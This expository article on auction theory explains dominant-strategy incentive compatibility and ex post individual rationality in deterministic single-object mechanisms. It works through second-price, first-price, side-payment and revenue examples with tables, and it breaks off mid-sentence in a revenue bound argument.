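# Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and ex post individual rationality in deterministic single-object mechanisms

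## What is a single-object mechanism?

In auction theory, a single-object mechanism is a set of rules for selling one indivisible object, such as a painting or a broadcasting licence, to one of several bidders. The rules determine who gets the object and how much each bidder pays. The seller must set them without knowing how much each bidder is willing to pay, and a bidder who hopes for a low price has good reason not to reveal this.

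Two conditions are standard tests of such rules. Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), each bidder does best by reporting their true value for the object, whatever the others report. Under ex post individual rationality (EPIR), a bidder who reports truthfully never ends up worse off than by staying away. "Ex post" means after the event, so the guarantee has to hold whatever the reports turn out to be. Both conditions are easiest to study in deterministic mechanisms, which involve no randomness.

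The theory goes back to 1961, when the economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, compared several ways of selling a single object and proposed one in which bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) asked which of all possible selling procedures earns the seller the most.

### Values and payoffs

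Bidders 1 to n compete for an object. Bidder i has a value v_i, which is the most that bidder i would pay for the object, and nobody else knows v_i. A bidder who gets the object has a payoff equal to their value minus their payment. Every other bidder's payoff is minus their payment, or zero if losers pay nothing. For example, a bidder with a value of 80 has a payoff of 15 from buying at 65 and −10 from buying at 90. Staying out of the sale always gives a payoff of zero.

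This model of a buyer leaves out budgets. It also leaves out envy, since bidder i does not care which rival wins. Finally, it assumes that values are private. Myerson explained what this means with the example of a painting. A bidder may be unsure how much the others enjoy looking at it, but learning their tastes gives the bidder no reason to change what they would pay. A rival might also know whether the painting is an old master or a copy, and then a low estimate from that rival is a reason to pay less. Vickrey's model has only uncertainty about tastes, and economists now call this the private-values case. Myerson allowed for some of both.

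A profile is a list with one value, or one report, for each bidder. We write v for the whole profile (v_1, …, v_n) and v_-i for the profile without bidder i's entry. The full profile can then be written as (v_i, v_-i), which is useful for varying one bidder's report while holding the others fixed.

### Actions, strategies and outcomes

In *Foundations of Mechanism Design*, Garg, Narahari and Gujar define a mechanism as a set of actions open to each bidder and a rule that turns the chosen actions into an outcome. For a single object, the outcome specifies who wins it, if anyone, and what each bidder pays. The actions can be almost anything, from writing down a number to nodding repeatedly at an auctioneer.

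A strategy is a plan that assigns an action to every value the bidder might have. For example, "bid half my value" is a strategy, and a bidder with a value of 80 who follows it takes the action of bidding 40. The seller sees only the bid, not the bidder's strategy or value.

In a direct mechanism each bidder's only action is to report a value, which may be a false one. Two functions then describe everything. The allocation rule x_i(v) shows whether bidder i gets the object when the reports are v: 1 for yes, 0 for no. The payment rule p_i(v) is the amount that bidder i pays. Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, use the word "mechanism" for just this pair. (Myerson's letters run the other way: his p is the probability of getting the object and his x is the payment.) A bidder whose true value is v_i, and who reports r while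 the others report v_-i, has the payoff

v_i · x_i(r, v_-i) − p_i(r, v_-i).

An agent's report r affects their utility only through the allocation and payment functions. Misreporting can therefore change whether the agent gets the object and how much they pay, but not their true value for the object.

Every other mechanism is indirect. Much of the theory deals only with direct mechanisms because they can reproduce whatever an indirect mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a theorem known as the revelation principle.

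### A second-price auction with a reserve price

A sealed-bid second-price auction with a reserve price of 50 is an example of a single-object mechanism. Each bidder privately reports a number. If no report reaches 50, the seller keeps the object. Otherwise the bidder with the highest report wins and pays the second-highest report or 50, whichever is larger. Losers pay nothing, and if two bidders tie for the highest report, the lower-numbered bidder wins. Vickrey described the second-price rule without a reserve, as a sealed-bid counterpart to the open ascending auction. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the rule to nineteenth-century stamp collecting, before Vickrey.

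If three bidders have values of 80, 65 and 40 and report them truthfully, bidder 1 wins and pays 65, for a payoff of 15. The reserve does not affect the price. If the values are instead 80, 45 and 40, bidder 1 still wins, but the second-highest report is below the reserve of 50, so the price is 50 and the payoff is 30. In symbols, x_1(80, 45, 40) = 1 and p_1(80, 45, 40) = 50, while both functions are 0 for bidders 2 and 3. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here, essentially because a winner's own report never sets the price.

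All this assumes that the seller follows the rules. With reports of 80, 45 and 40, a dishonest seller could invent a fourth bid of 79 and collect 79. Vickrey recognized this risk and suggested that a trustworthy third party receive and certify the bids. Most later work assumes that the seller will honor their commitment to the rules, as Ganesh and Zhang (2025) point out in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*. They replace that assumption with cryptography.

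In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. Bidding one's full value always gives a payoff of zero, so bidders offer less than their value, by an amount that depends on how they expect the others to bid.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one left buys the object at the price where the last rival quit. A bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, so if three bidders value the object at 80, 65 and 40, the clock stops at 65.

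The clock auction is clearly indirect, since each bidder makes a series of decisions to stay or leave. Authors disagree about the first-price auction. Ganesh and Zhang class it as direct because each bidder submits a single number that could be a value. Garg and colleagues class it as indirect unless the permitted bids are exactly the possible values. The label matters little. If the seller treats first-price bids as reported values, the auction becomes a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is a poor choice, so calling a mechanism direct does not imply that bidders should report honestly.

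### Deterministic mechanisms and lotteries

A mechanism is deterministic if the bidders' actions alone determine the winner and the payments. In a direct mechanism, this means that x_i(v) is 0 or 1 and p_i(v) is a nonrandom amount for every bidder i at every profile v. Because there is only one object, the x_i(v) add up to at most 1, and to 0 when the seller keeps it. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 0-or-1 test. The bidders' values may still be random draws, in which case the seller's revenue is uncertain too.

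In his analysis of sealed bids, Vickrey broke ties by a random draw, which strictly speaking makes the auction a randomized mechanism. Garg and colleagues keep it deterministic by giving the object to the lowest-numbered of the tied bidders.

By contrast, *Mechanism Design and Approximation* (Hartline, 2013) describes a lottery mechanism in which the seller picks one bidder uniformly at random and gives them the object for free. With three bidders, x_i(v) = 1/3 for each of them at every profile, where x_i now stands for a probability. If their values are 80, 65 and 40, the winner's value averages about 61.7, compared with 80 in the second-price auction. When one of n bidders has a high value and the others have almost none, the average is barely above 1/n of the highest value. Nobody gains by lying, but only because reports have no effect.

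When a mechanism uses chance, v_i · x_i − p_i is an expected payoff, and treating it as the bidder's goal assumes that bidders are indifferent to risk. A deterministic mechanism gives each bidder a definite payoff at each profile, so comparing honesty with lying needs no such assumption. Usage of the word *lottery* varies slightly. Here it covers any mechanism that may use chance to choose the winner or set the payments, with deterministic mechanisms as a special case. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026) notes a similar usage.

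### Dominant strategies and good guesses

A dominant strategy gives a bidder at least as high a payoff as any alternative, whatever the others do, though it may tie with some of them. If the rivals in the second-price auction report 65 and 40, bidder 1, who values the object at 80, can report 66, 80 or 1,000 and win at a price of 65, for a payoff of 15. Reporting 80 is still dominant because no other report ever gives a higher payoff.

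Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Dominant Strategies*, their slides for a game theory course, distinguish this "very weak" dominance from strict dominance, in which one strategy is better than the other whatever the opponents do. The usual example of strict dominance is the prisoner's dilemma, where each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. Truthful reporting cannot be strictly dominant in a deterministic auction. According to *Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (2018), truth is strictly the best report in every case only if a bidder's allocation rises strictly with the report. A deterministic allocation is either 0 or 1, so it can rise only once, and over most of the range a small lie makes no difference.

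A best reply to a guess about the others is much easier to find than a dominant strategy. Suppose that in a first-price auction with two bidders and no reserve, bidder 1 has a value of 80 and guesses that the rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that the rival will bid half of it. A bid of b, up to 50, then wins with probability 2b/100, so the expected payoff is (80 − b) × 2b/100, which peaks at 32 when b = 40. Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, shows for the general case that if each bidder bids half their value, neither can gain on average by changing their bid.

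The answer depends on the guess being right. If the rival bids 45, the bid of 40 loses, while a bid of 46 would have earned 34. When Hartline gave 21 students random values, paired their bids in first-price auctions and paid the winners real money, the students tended to bid more than half their values, which is more than the theory predicts. Vickrey thought a great merit of the second-price rule was that bidders don't have to guess what their rivals will bid, since each only needs to work out what the object is worth to them.

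In an auction with several rounds, rivals can react to what they see, so the recommended strategy is dominant only if it is best against every plan they might follow, including plans that make no sense for them. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) states this requirement explicitly.

### What the seller knows and wants

A seller usually knows something about the bidders' values. Myerson represents this knowledge as a probability distribution over those values, so the seller does not know bidder 2's value but does know how likely it is to be below 60. The seller's usual aim is to maximise either revenue, which is the sum of the payments, or welfare, which is the winner's value (zero if the object is not sold). At values of 80, 65 and 40, the second-price auction yields revenue of 65 and welfare of 80. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) note that maximising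 welfare in a single-item auction just means giving the item to the bidder who values it most.

A reserve price can raise revenue while lowering welfare. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a reserve, a second-price auction yields average revenue of 33.3 and average welfare of 66.7. Suppose the seller instead sets a reserve of 50. A quarter of the time both values are below 50, and the seller keeps the object. Half the time exactly one value is above 50, and that bidder pays 50. In the remaining quarter both are above 50, and the winner pays 66.7 on average. Average revenue rises to 41.7 and average welfare falls to 58.3. A reserve of 50 maximizes average revenue for this distribution. If values were spread evenly from 0 to 200, the revenue-maximizing reserve would be 100.

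DSIC and EPIR depend on neither the distribution of bidders' values nor the seller's aim. In *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010) look for the most profitable deterministic auction when one bidder's value may carry information about another's. They write both conditions as inequalities that must hold at every profile of values, and use the distribution only to calculate expected profit. A second-price auction therefore satisfies both conditions with a reserve of 50, 100 or zero, whatever the seller believes about the bidders. This has appealed to theorists who are wary of models in which everyone shares the same beliefs. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* describes strong conditions of this kind as the method the literature converged on for relying less on common knowledge.

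## What does dominant-strategy incentive compatibility require?

Written out for a direct mechanism, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) requires that for every bidder i, every value v_i, every alternative report r and every list v_-i of the others' reports,

v_i · x_i(v_i, v_-i) − p_i(v_i, v_-i) ≥ v_i · x_i(r, v_-i) − p_i(r, v_-i).

The left side is bidder i's payoff from reporting truthfully, and the right side is the payoff from misreporting. Many authors call a mechanism that satisfies this condition "truthful" or "strategy-proof". According to Garg and colleagues, Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972.

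The inequality must hold for every bidder, so a mechanism fails if even one bidder has a reason to lie. It must hold for every v_i because the seller doesn't know v_i. The truth has to be best for a bidder whose value is 80 and also for one whose value is 5. The inequality must also hold for every alternative report, whether the bidder understates the value to get a low price or overstates it to win. The most demanding requirement is that it hold for every v_-i, so the truth must be best whether the others' reports are honest or dishonest, likely or absurd. Both sides of the inequality contain the same v_-i, so a bidder who learned the rivals' reports still could not gain by lying.

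Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value of 20, 50 or 80. Bidder 1 has three possible values, two possible lies for each, and three reports that the rival might make, which gives 18 inequalities. Bidder 2 has 18 more, and the mechanism must satisfy all 36. With three bidders and ten possible values each, there are 27,000 inequalities.

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is a property of the allocation rule and the payment rule together. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen (2003), in *Incentive Compatibility in Multi-unit Auctions*, also call an allocation rule "truthful" if some payment rule makes the pair incentive compatible in dominant strategies.

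### Why the second-price auction passes

In a second-price auction, a bidder with value v_i faces a price c, the larger of the highest rival report and the reserve price. The bidder wins the object and pays c if they report more than c, and loses and pays nothing if they report less. If they report exactly c, the tie-breaking rule decides whether they win. Every report therefore gives the bidder a payoff of either v_i − c or 0.

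If v_i is above c, agent i wins by reporting truthfully and earns v_i − c, which is positive. Any other winning report gives the same payoff, because the price is still c, and a losing report gives zero.

If v_i is below c, a truthful report loses and earns 0, as does any lower report. A higher report either still loses or wins at a price above v_i, which gives a negative payoff. Borodin and Boutilier (2014), in *CSC 200 Lecture Slides*, divide the losing bidder's options into the same cases.

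If v_i equals c, winning and losing both give 0, so no report does better than another.

The proof works for any c, and so for any rival reports, honest or not. It involves no probabilities. It also doesn't depend on the bidder's attitude to risk, a point that Kagel and Levin (1993) stress in *Independent Private Value Auctions*. DSIC is a fact about payoffs, though, and bidders may fail to notice it. Most of Kagel and Levin's laboratory subjects did not find the dominant strategy. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 27% of bids were within five cents of the bidder's value and 67% were higher. Kagel and Levin suggest that overbidding persists because it seldom hurts. Winners lost money only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise the result seemed to confirm that a high bid improves the odds of winning at no cost.

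### Two rules that fail

In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. If bidders with values 10, 8 and 6 bid truthfully, the bidder with value 10 wins and pays 6, and the bidder with value 8 has a payoff of 0. If the bidder with value 8 bid 11 instead, that bidder would win at a price of 6, for a payoff of 2. The inequality therefore fails for v_i = 8, r = 11 and v_-i = (10, 6), because it would require 0 to be at least 2.

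The same lie would have been a mistake against rivals bidding 10 and 9, because the price would then have been 9. Kagel and Levin explain that overbidding is profitable on average because bidding slightly above one's value changes the result only if the highest rival bid lies between the value and the bid. The price is then the second-highest rival bid, which is probably below the value. Underbidding never helps. The third-price auction has the same allocation rule as the second-price auction, so its failure to be incentive compatible is due entirely to the payments. Kagel and Levin devised the format for the laboratory, where more than 80% of bids exceeded the bidder's value.

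A direct mechanism that gives the object to the highest bidder and charges half of that bidder's report is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible. A bidder who values the object at 80 and faces a rival report of 20 pays 40 if honest, for a payoff of 40. Reporting 21 would also win, at a price of 10.50, for a payoff of 69.50.

However, the bidder can exploit this failure only if they know or guess that the rival will report 20. If the rival reports 30, a bidder who reports 21 loses and forgoes a payoff of 40.

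### Truth as the best report on average

Suppose the two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the rival reports honestly. In a first-price auction, the equilibrium bid would be half the bidder's value. The half-price rule applies this halving automatically, so reporting truthfully is best on average. A bidder whose value is 80 has an expected payoff of 32 from reporting truthfully and only 14.6 from reporting 21.

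A mechanism like this one is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC). For every bidder i, value v_i and alternative report r, the truth must be best on average:

E[v_i · x_i(v_i, v_-i) − p_i(v_i, v_-i)] ≥ E[v_i · x_i(r, v_-i) − p_i(r, v_-i)].

Here E is the average over the others' values, weighted by the beliefs of a bidder with value v_i, assuming the others report truthfully. With two bidders and three possible values each, DSIC requires 36 inequalities. BIC requires 12, each a weighted average of three of those 36.

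Unlike DSIC, BIC depends on the number of bidders and their beliefs about each other's values. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid in the first-price auction is two-thirds of the value, by Kagel and Levin's formula. The half-price rule then charges too little, and a bidder who values the object at 60 does best to report 80. With only one rival, a bidder who values the object at 80 and thinks the rival's value is between 0 and 50 can report 50, win for certain and pay 25, rather than report truthfully and pay 40.

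### Every belief, and every profile

A DSIC mechanism is BIC under any beliefs, because each BIC inequality is an average of DSIC inequalities. Conversely, a mechanism that is BIC under all beliefs is DSIC. If a bidder is certain that the others' values are v_-i, the average has only one term, so the BIC inequality is the DSIC inequality for v_-i. Since this works for every v_-i, all the DSIC inequalities hold. In the half-price rule, the inequality that fails is the one for a bidder who is certain that the rival's value is 20. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit this equivalence to work by John Ledyard in 1978 and by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris in 2001.

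Ex post incentive compatibility requires truthful reporting to be best for each bidder at every profile of true values, provided the others are truthful. A bidder who later learned everyone's value would therefore not regret having been honest. DSIC also requires truthful reporting to be best when rivals lie, but the two conditions are equivalent with private values. Rivals' reports of 65 and 40, for example, affect bidder i in the same way whether or not they are honest, and every list of reports would be honest for some set of rivals. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) states the equivalence for private-value settings in general.

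Ex post incentive compatibility and DSIC differ when one bidder's information affects what the object is worth to another. Suppose two bidders each estimate a painting's quality, and the painting is worth a bidder's own estimate plus half the rival's. The bidder who reports the higher estimate wins and pays 1.5 times the lower report. If the estimates are 80 and 40 and both bidders report honestly, bidder 1 pays 60 for a painting worth 100. Whenever both are honest, the winner's payoff is the gap between the two estimates, and neither could have gained by misreporting. But if bidder 2's estimate is 40 and they report 70, an honest bidder 1 pays 105 for a painting worth 100 and would have done better to lose. The rule is therefore ex post incentive compatible but not DSIC. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) uses a single-object auction of this type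 as its main example.

### Why a seller with beliefs might still want DSIC

A seller who is confident about the bidders' beliefs has no obvious reason to require a mechanism to work under every other belief. Every DSIC mechanism is also BIC, so the best DSIC mechanism cannot earn the seller more than the best BIC mechanism.

The usual defence of DSIC begins with Robert Wilson, who complained in 1987 that game theory treats too much as common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Wilson thought the rules of an auction might be common knowledge, but not one bidder's estimate of another's preferences. He wrote, "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality." Bergemann and Morris note that practitioners also often find theoretically optimal mechanisms too complicated and too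 sensitive to details that nobody knows. But they consider the usual response of imposing a stronger condition such as DSIC somewhat ad hoc. They would rather model the designer's ignorance explicitly and see whether simple rules emerge.

In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely explain why this is not obvious. A seller who doesn't know what the bidders believe could ask them. The less the seller assumes, the more there is to ask, so a seller who knows little seems to need a more complicated mechanism. In the extreme case, bidders would report their beliefs about the others' values, their beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end.

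In one of their examples, bidder 1's value is 4 or 9, bidder 2's is 5 or 11, and these values are correlated. The table compares the best DSIC rule with one that adds a bet, in the style of Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's work in the 1980s. Chung and Ely's definition of DSIC also requires that a truthful bidder never lose by taking part.

| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Probability | Best DSIC rule | Rule with a bet |
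|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 0.3 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 11 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 11 |
| 9 | 11 | 0.1 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 11 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.3 | No sale | Bidder 2 wins, pays 14 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.3 | Bidder 1 wins, pays 9 | Bidder 1 wins, pays 9; bidder 2 receives 9 |
| | | Average revenue | 7.1 | 8.6 |

Under the DSIC rule, the seller gives up a sale in the third row. If the seller sold to bidder 2 for 5 there, a bidder 2 who values the object at 11 could report 5 and pay 5 against the same rival, and the seller would lose more than the sale brought in.

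The second rule sells anyway and attaches a bet to the report of 5. Bidder 2 pays an extra 9 if bidder 1's value is 4 and receives 9 if it is 9. If the bidders' beliefs match the probabilities in the table, a bidder 2 with value 5 considers the two cases equally likely and expects to break even. A bidder 2 with value 11 thinks there is a three-in-four chance that bidder 1's value is 4, so they expect to lose on the bet exactly what they would otherwise gain by reporting 5. On average, the seller collects the higher of the two values.

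Now suppose the values stay the same and only the beliefs change. If a bidder 2 with value 5 believes that bidder 1 has value 4 with probability 3/5, the bet now has an expected loss of 1.8, so this bidder stays out. If a bidder 2 with value 11 considers the two cases equally likely, reporting 5 now has an expected payoff of 3, so this bidder lies. With both changes, average revenue falls to 6.9, below the 7.1 that the DSIC rule yields under any beliefs.

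Chung and Ely prove that something similar happens to every mechanism if the distribution of values is regular. Their seller trusts an estimate of the distribution, perhaps from data on past auctions, but has no reliable information about bidders' beliefs, which nobody observes. The seller therefore ranks mechanisms by their average revenue under the worst possible beliefs. In the regular case, no BIC mechanism has a better worst case than the best DSIC mechanism, because there is a single set of beliefs under which no BIC mechanism earns more on average. Under these beliefs, each bidder believes about the rivals what the seller would believe after learning only that the bidder's value is at least its actual level. In the example, this gives bidder 2 with value 5 the three-in-five belief that made them refuse the bet.

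Regularity is a condition on virtual values. If possible values are a distance Δ apart, bidder i's virtual value is

v_i − Δ × (probability that i's value is higher) / (probability that it is exactly v_i),

with both probabilities conditional on the others' values. The deduction reflects the discount that bidders with higher values can claim once the seller is willing to sell at v_i. A distribution is regular if, once bidder i's virtual value has caught up with a rival's or with zero, it stays ahead as v_i rises. One sufficient condition is that the values are positively correlated in a strong sense called affiliation and that the chance of having exactly a given value, relative to the chance of having a higher one, increases with the value. If the bidders are also alike in the seller's eyes, the best DSIC mechanism is an ascending auction with a suitable reserve price, which gives a justification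 for a very common way of selling.

The worst-case beliefs in the proof generally don't come from a common prior, a single distribution from which all bidders derive their beliefs. If the seller considered only beliefs derived from a common prior, no set of beliefs would play the same role for the example in the table. This doesn't trouble Chung and Ely, because a common prior is itself the sort of shared knowledge that Wilson wanted to do without.

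The argument weakens outside the regular case. In another of their examples, bidder 1 values the object at 5 or 10 and bidder 2 values it at 2 or 4. The values are 10 and 2 with probability 1/2, 5 and 2 with probability 1/3, and 5 and 4 with probability 1/6. The best DSIC rule sells to bidder 1 at 10 when possible and otherwise to bidder 2 at 2, for average revenue of 6. Yet whatever the seller thinks about the bidders' beliefs, some other mechanism earns more. For example, a bidder 2 with value 4 may see at least a one-in-twelve chance that bidder 1 has value 10, a combination the seller knows is impossible. The seller can then charge slightly more than 2 for a promise to deliver the object in that case too. If bidder 2 considers the chance smaller, their belief differs enough from that of a bidder 2 with value 2 that the seller can use a bet to separate the two types.

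In this example the mechanism that beats DSIC varies with the beliefs, so a seller who knows nothing about beliefs may not know which to choose. Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, working with Yi-Chun Chen, found a setting where one mechanism earns strictly more than the best DSIC mechanism under every possible set of beliefs. In that setting, two traders have not yet settled who will buy and who will sell. Li also extended the result favouring DSIC from auctions to standard bilateral trade and public goods, under regularity conditions. For a single object, then, the worst-case defence of DSIC holds in the regular case, but Chung and Ely did not prove it beyond that case.

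### When DSIC costs nothing

If values are independent and the mechanism may use lotteries, the seller can replace any BIC mechanism with a DSIC one that gives a bidder with a given value the same chance of winning and the same average payment. Both are averages over the other bidders' values, which economists call interim expectations. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (Manelli and Vincent, 2010) proves this equivalence.

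In a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 100, a bidder who values the object at 80 wins 80% of the time and pays 40 on average when they win, as under the half-price rule.

*On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extended the result to a broader class of collective decisions. Its DSIC mechanism preserves each participant's expected payoff given their own value, average welfare, and average payments, so the seller's average revenue is also unchanged. The winner at a particular profile of values may change.

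They illustrate this with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be low or high. Each bidder wins with probability 1/2 if the values are equal and 1/4 if they differ; otherwise the seller keeps the object. On average a bidder wins with probability 3/8 whether their value is low or high, so suitable payments make the rule BIC. No payments can make it DSIC, because against a low rival a higher report lowers the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/4. The equivalent DSIC rule gives each bidder the object with probability 3/8 at every profile.

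The general proof selects, from all allocation rules with the same averages, the one whose squared probabilities have the smallest average. Suppose that under this rule a higher report lowered a bidder's chance against some rival reports. It would have to raise the chance against others, since the average does not fall. Moving the probabilities slightly closer together in both places would then preserve the averages and reduce the squares, so the rule would not have been the minimizer. Minimizing the squares typically creates lotteries, and without them the equivalence can fail.

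Gershkov and colleagues also show by example that the equivalence generally fails if values are correlated, if a bidder's value depends on others' information, if private information has several dimensions, or if payoffs are not linear in money. For correlated values, Kushnir (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation: The Case of Correlated Types*, recovers much of the equivalence, provided that a bidder's beliefs about the others vary enough with the bidder's own value. Kushnir adds a side payment to a second-price auction. Each bidder's side payment depends only on the rivals' reports, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy.

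Suppose two bidders each value the object at 40 or 80, and each believes the rival's value matches their own with probability 3/4. The seller pays each bidder 5 when the rival reports 40 and charges each bidder 15 when the rival reports 80. A bidder with value 40 expects to break even on these side payments. A bidder with value 80 expects to lose 10 on them and gain 10 in the auction. On average, the seller collects the full value of the object, and truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy. But a bidder with value 40 who faces a rival with value 80 pays 15 and does not get the object.

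## What does ex post individual rationality add?

A bidder may have every reason to report honestly in a mechanism and still end up wishing they had stayed at home. Ex post individual rationality (EPIR) rules this out. It requires that for every bidder i and every profile v,

v_i · x_i(v) − p_i(v) ≥ 0.

In a deterministic mechanism, ex post individual rationality means that a winner pays at most their value and a loser pays at most zero. A loser's payment p_i can be negative, in which case the seller pays them. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos also require payments to be nonnegative, so losers pay exactly zero.

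Under EPIR, only bidders who report truthfully are guaranteed not to lose money. A second-price auction satisfies EPIR, but a bidder with a value of 80 who reports 100 against a rival's report of 90 wins, pays 90 and loses 10.

### Honest bidders can still lose

Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction and also charges every bidder a mandatory fee of 10, win or lose. The fee lowers the payoff from every report by 10, so a bidder ranks the reports as before and truthful reporting is still dominant. The auction is therefore DSIC, but it violates EPIR because every loser has a payoff of −10.

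For the same reason, side payments like Kushnir's, which depend only on the other bidders' reports, preserve DSIC. Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* to design auctions by machine learning. They start from a family of auctions that generalizes the second-price auction and add a payment for each bidder, calculated from the rivals' reports. The added payment may exceed what the bidder gained in the auction, so they have to impose individual rationality as a separate constraint.

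Letting bidders avoid the fee by staying out doesn't solve the problem. A bidder with a value of 80 who pays 10 to enter comes out ahead if the highest rival bid is below 70 and loses money if it is above 70. Neither entering nor staying out is dominant, so the bidder has to guess what the rivals will bid. If a mechanism satisfies both DSIC and EPIR, taking part and reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy even for a bidder who is free to stay away.

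EPIR doesn't imply DSIC either. Under the first-price rule, a truthful bidder always gets a payoff of zero, which satisfies EPIR, but a bidder can sometimes gain by reporting less than their value.

### When can a bidder still walk away?

The two weaker versions of individual rationality differ from EPIR in what a bidder knows at their last chance to leave.

Under ex ante individual rationality, bidders decide whether to take part before they learn even their own values. The payoff only has to be non-negative on average over all profiles:

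E[v_i · x_i(v) − p_i(v)] ≥ 0.

Under interim individual rationality, a bidder knows their own value but not the others' reports, so their payoff averaged over the others' values must be non-negative for each v_i. Under EPIR, a bidder could leave even after seeing the result, so their payoff must be non-negative for every profile of values. EPIR implies the interim condition, which in turn implies the ex ante condition, because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative.

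Suppose two bidders with independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 compete in a second-price auction without a reserve. A bidder with value v wins with probability v/100 and gains v/2 on average when they win, so their expected payoff is v²/200. This is 32 for a value of 80 and 0.5 for a value of 10, and it averages 16.7 over all values.

Now suppose the seller charges each bidder an entry fee of 16.7 before anyone knows their value. Bidders expect to break even, so the ex ante condition holds. The seller collects 33.3 in fees and an average price of 33.3, for a total of 66.7, which equals average welfare. But a bidder who already knew their value would refuse to pay the fee if the value was below about 57.7, so the interim condition fails. EPIR also fails, since every loser pays 16.7 and gets nothing. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes this scheme as unrealistic for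 many single-item sales. It makes more sense for a long series of auctions, as in online advertising, where bidders could pay one fee before the series begins.

Sun and colleagues use a condition between interim individual rationality and EPIR. It requires a non-negative payoff only at profiles that can occur under the distribution of values. In one of their examples, two bidders' values always add up to the same total, say 100. The seller could run a second-price auction and charge bidder 1 an extra 100 − 2v_2 whenever v_2 is below 50, with the same rule for bidder 2. With values of 70 and 30, bidder 1 pays the price of 30 plus an extra 40, which is their full value, and bidder 2 pays nothing. At every profile that can occur, the winner likewise pays their full value and the loser pays nothing. The mechanism violates EPIR because at values of 60 and 30, which cannot occur, bidder 1 would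 pay 70 for an object worth 60.

Sun and colleagues defend the weaker condition by arguing that bidders in a DSIC mechanism report truthfully, so impossible profiles never occur. But the seller must then know which profiles are impossible, which EPIR does not require. If every profile has positive probability, the two conditions are the same.

### One sale at 14, 15 and 16

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 10 or 20. Both values are 10 with probability 0.4, both are 20 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed profiles has probability 0.1. A bidder who knows their own value therefore believes that the rival has the same value with probability 0.8. The higher of the two values averages 16, so the seller's expected revenue cannot exceed 16 if bidders stay out whenever they expect to lose money.

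A second-price auction earns 20 if both values are 20 and 10 otherwise, for an average of 14. The bidders keep the remaining surplus, which averages 2. A bidder with a value of 10 always gets zero, while a bidder with a value of 20 gains 10 if the rival's value is 10 and zero otherwise, for an average of 2.

The seller can recover this gain with a side payment of the same kind as Kushnir's. Suppose each bidder receives a if the rival reports 10 and pays b if the rival reports 20. A bidder with a value of 10 should break even on this, and a bidder with a value of 20 should lose 2:

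0.8a − 0.2b = 0

0.2a − 0.8b = −2

The solution is a = 2/3 and b = 8/3. Truthful reporting is still dominant, and the mechanism is interim individually rational, since each bidder expects a payoff of zero. The seller earns 16 on average, as much as if they knew both values in advance. But a bidder with a value of 10 who faces a rival with a value of 20 gets nothing and pays 8/3. If both values are 20, the winner pays 22.67 for an object worth 20, and the loser pays 8/3.

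Under EPIR, the seller can earn at most 15. In one mechanism that achieves this, the seller first offers the object to bidder 1 at a price equal to bidder 2's report. Bidder 1 buys if their report is at least that high. Otherwise, bidder 2 buys at 20 if they reported 20. The table compares the seller's revenue at each profile.

| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Probability | Second-price auction | With side payments | Best rule under EPIR |
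|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 8.67 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 25.33 | 20 |
| | | Average revenue | 14 | 16 | 15 |

This rule is DSIC for bidder 1, who faces a price they can't influence. Bidder 2 can win only by reporting 20 when bidder 1 reports 10, and then pays 20. Winning gives bidder 2 a payoff of 0 if their value is 20 and −10 if it is 10, so they never gain by lying. The rule is also ex post individually rational, because truthful bidders never lose money.

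To see why no mechanism that satisfies DSIC and EPIR can earn more than 15, consider what happens when both values are 10. Suppose bidder 1 wins. By EPIR, bidder 1 pays at most 10. If bidder 1's value were 20 and bidder 2's were still 10, bidder 1 could report 10 and get the object for the same price, for a payoff of at least 10. DSIC therefore requires that an honest bidder 1 have a payoff of at least 10 at the profile (20, 10). The object is worth at most 20 there, and EPIR doesn't allow bidder 2 a negative payoff, so the seller earns at most 10. At each of the other profiles, revenue can't exceed the higher value. Average revenue is therefore at most

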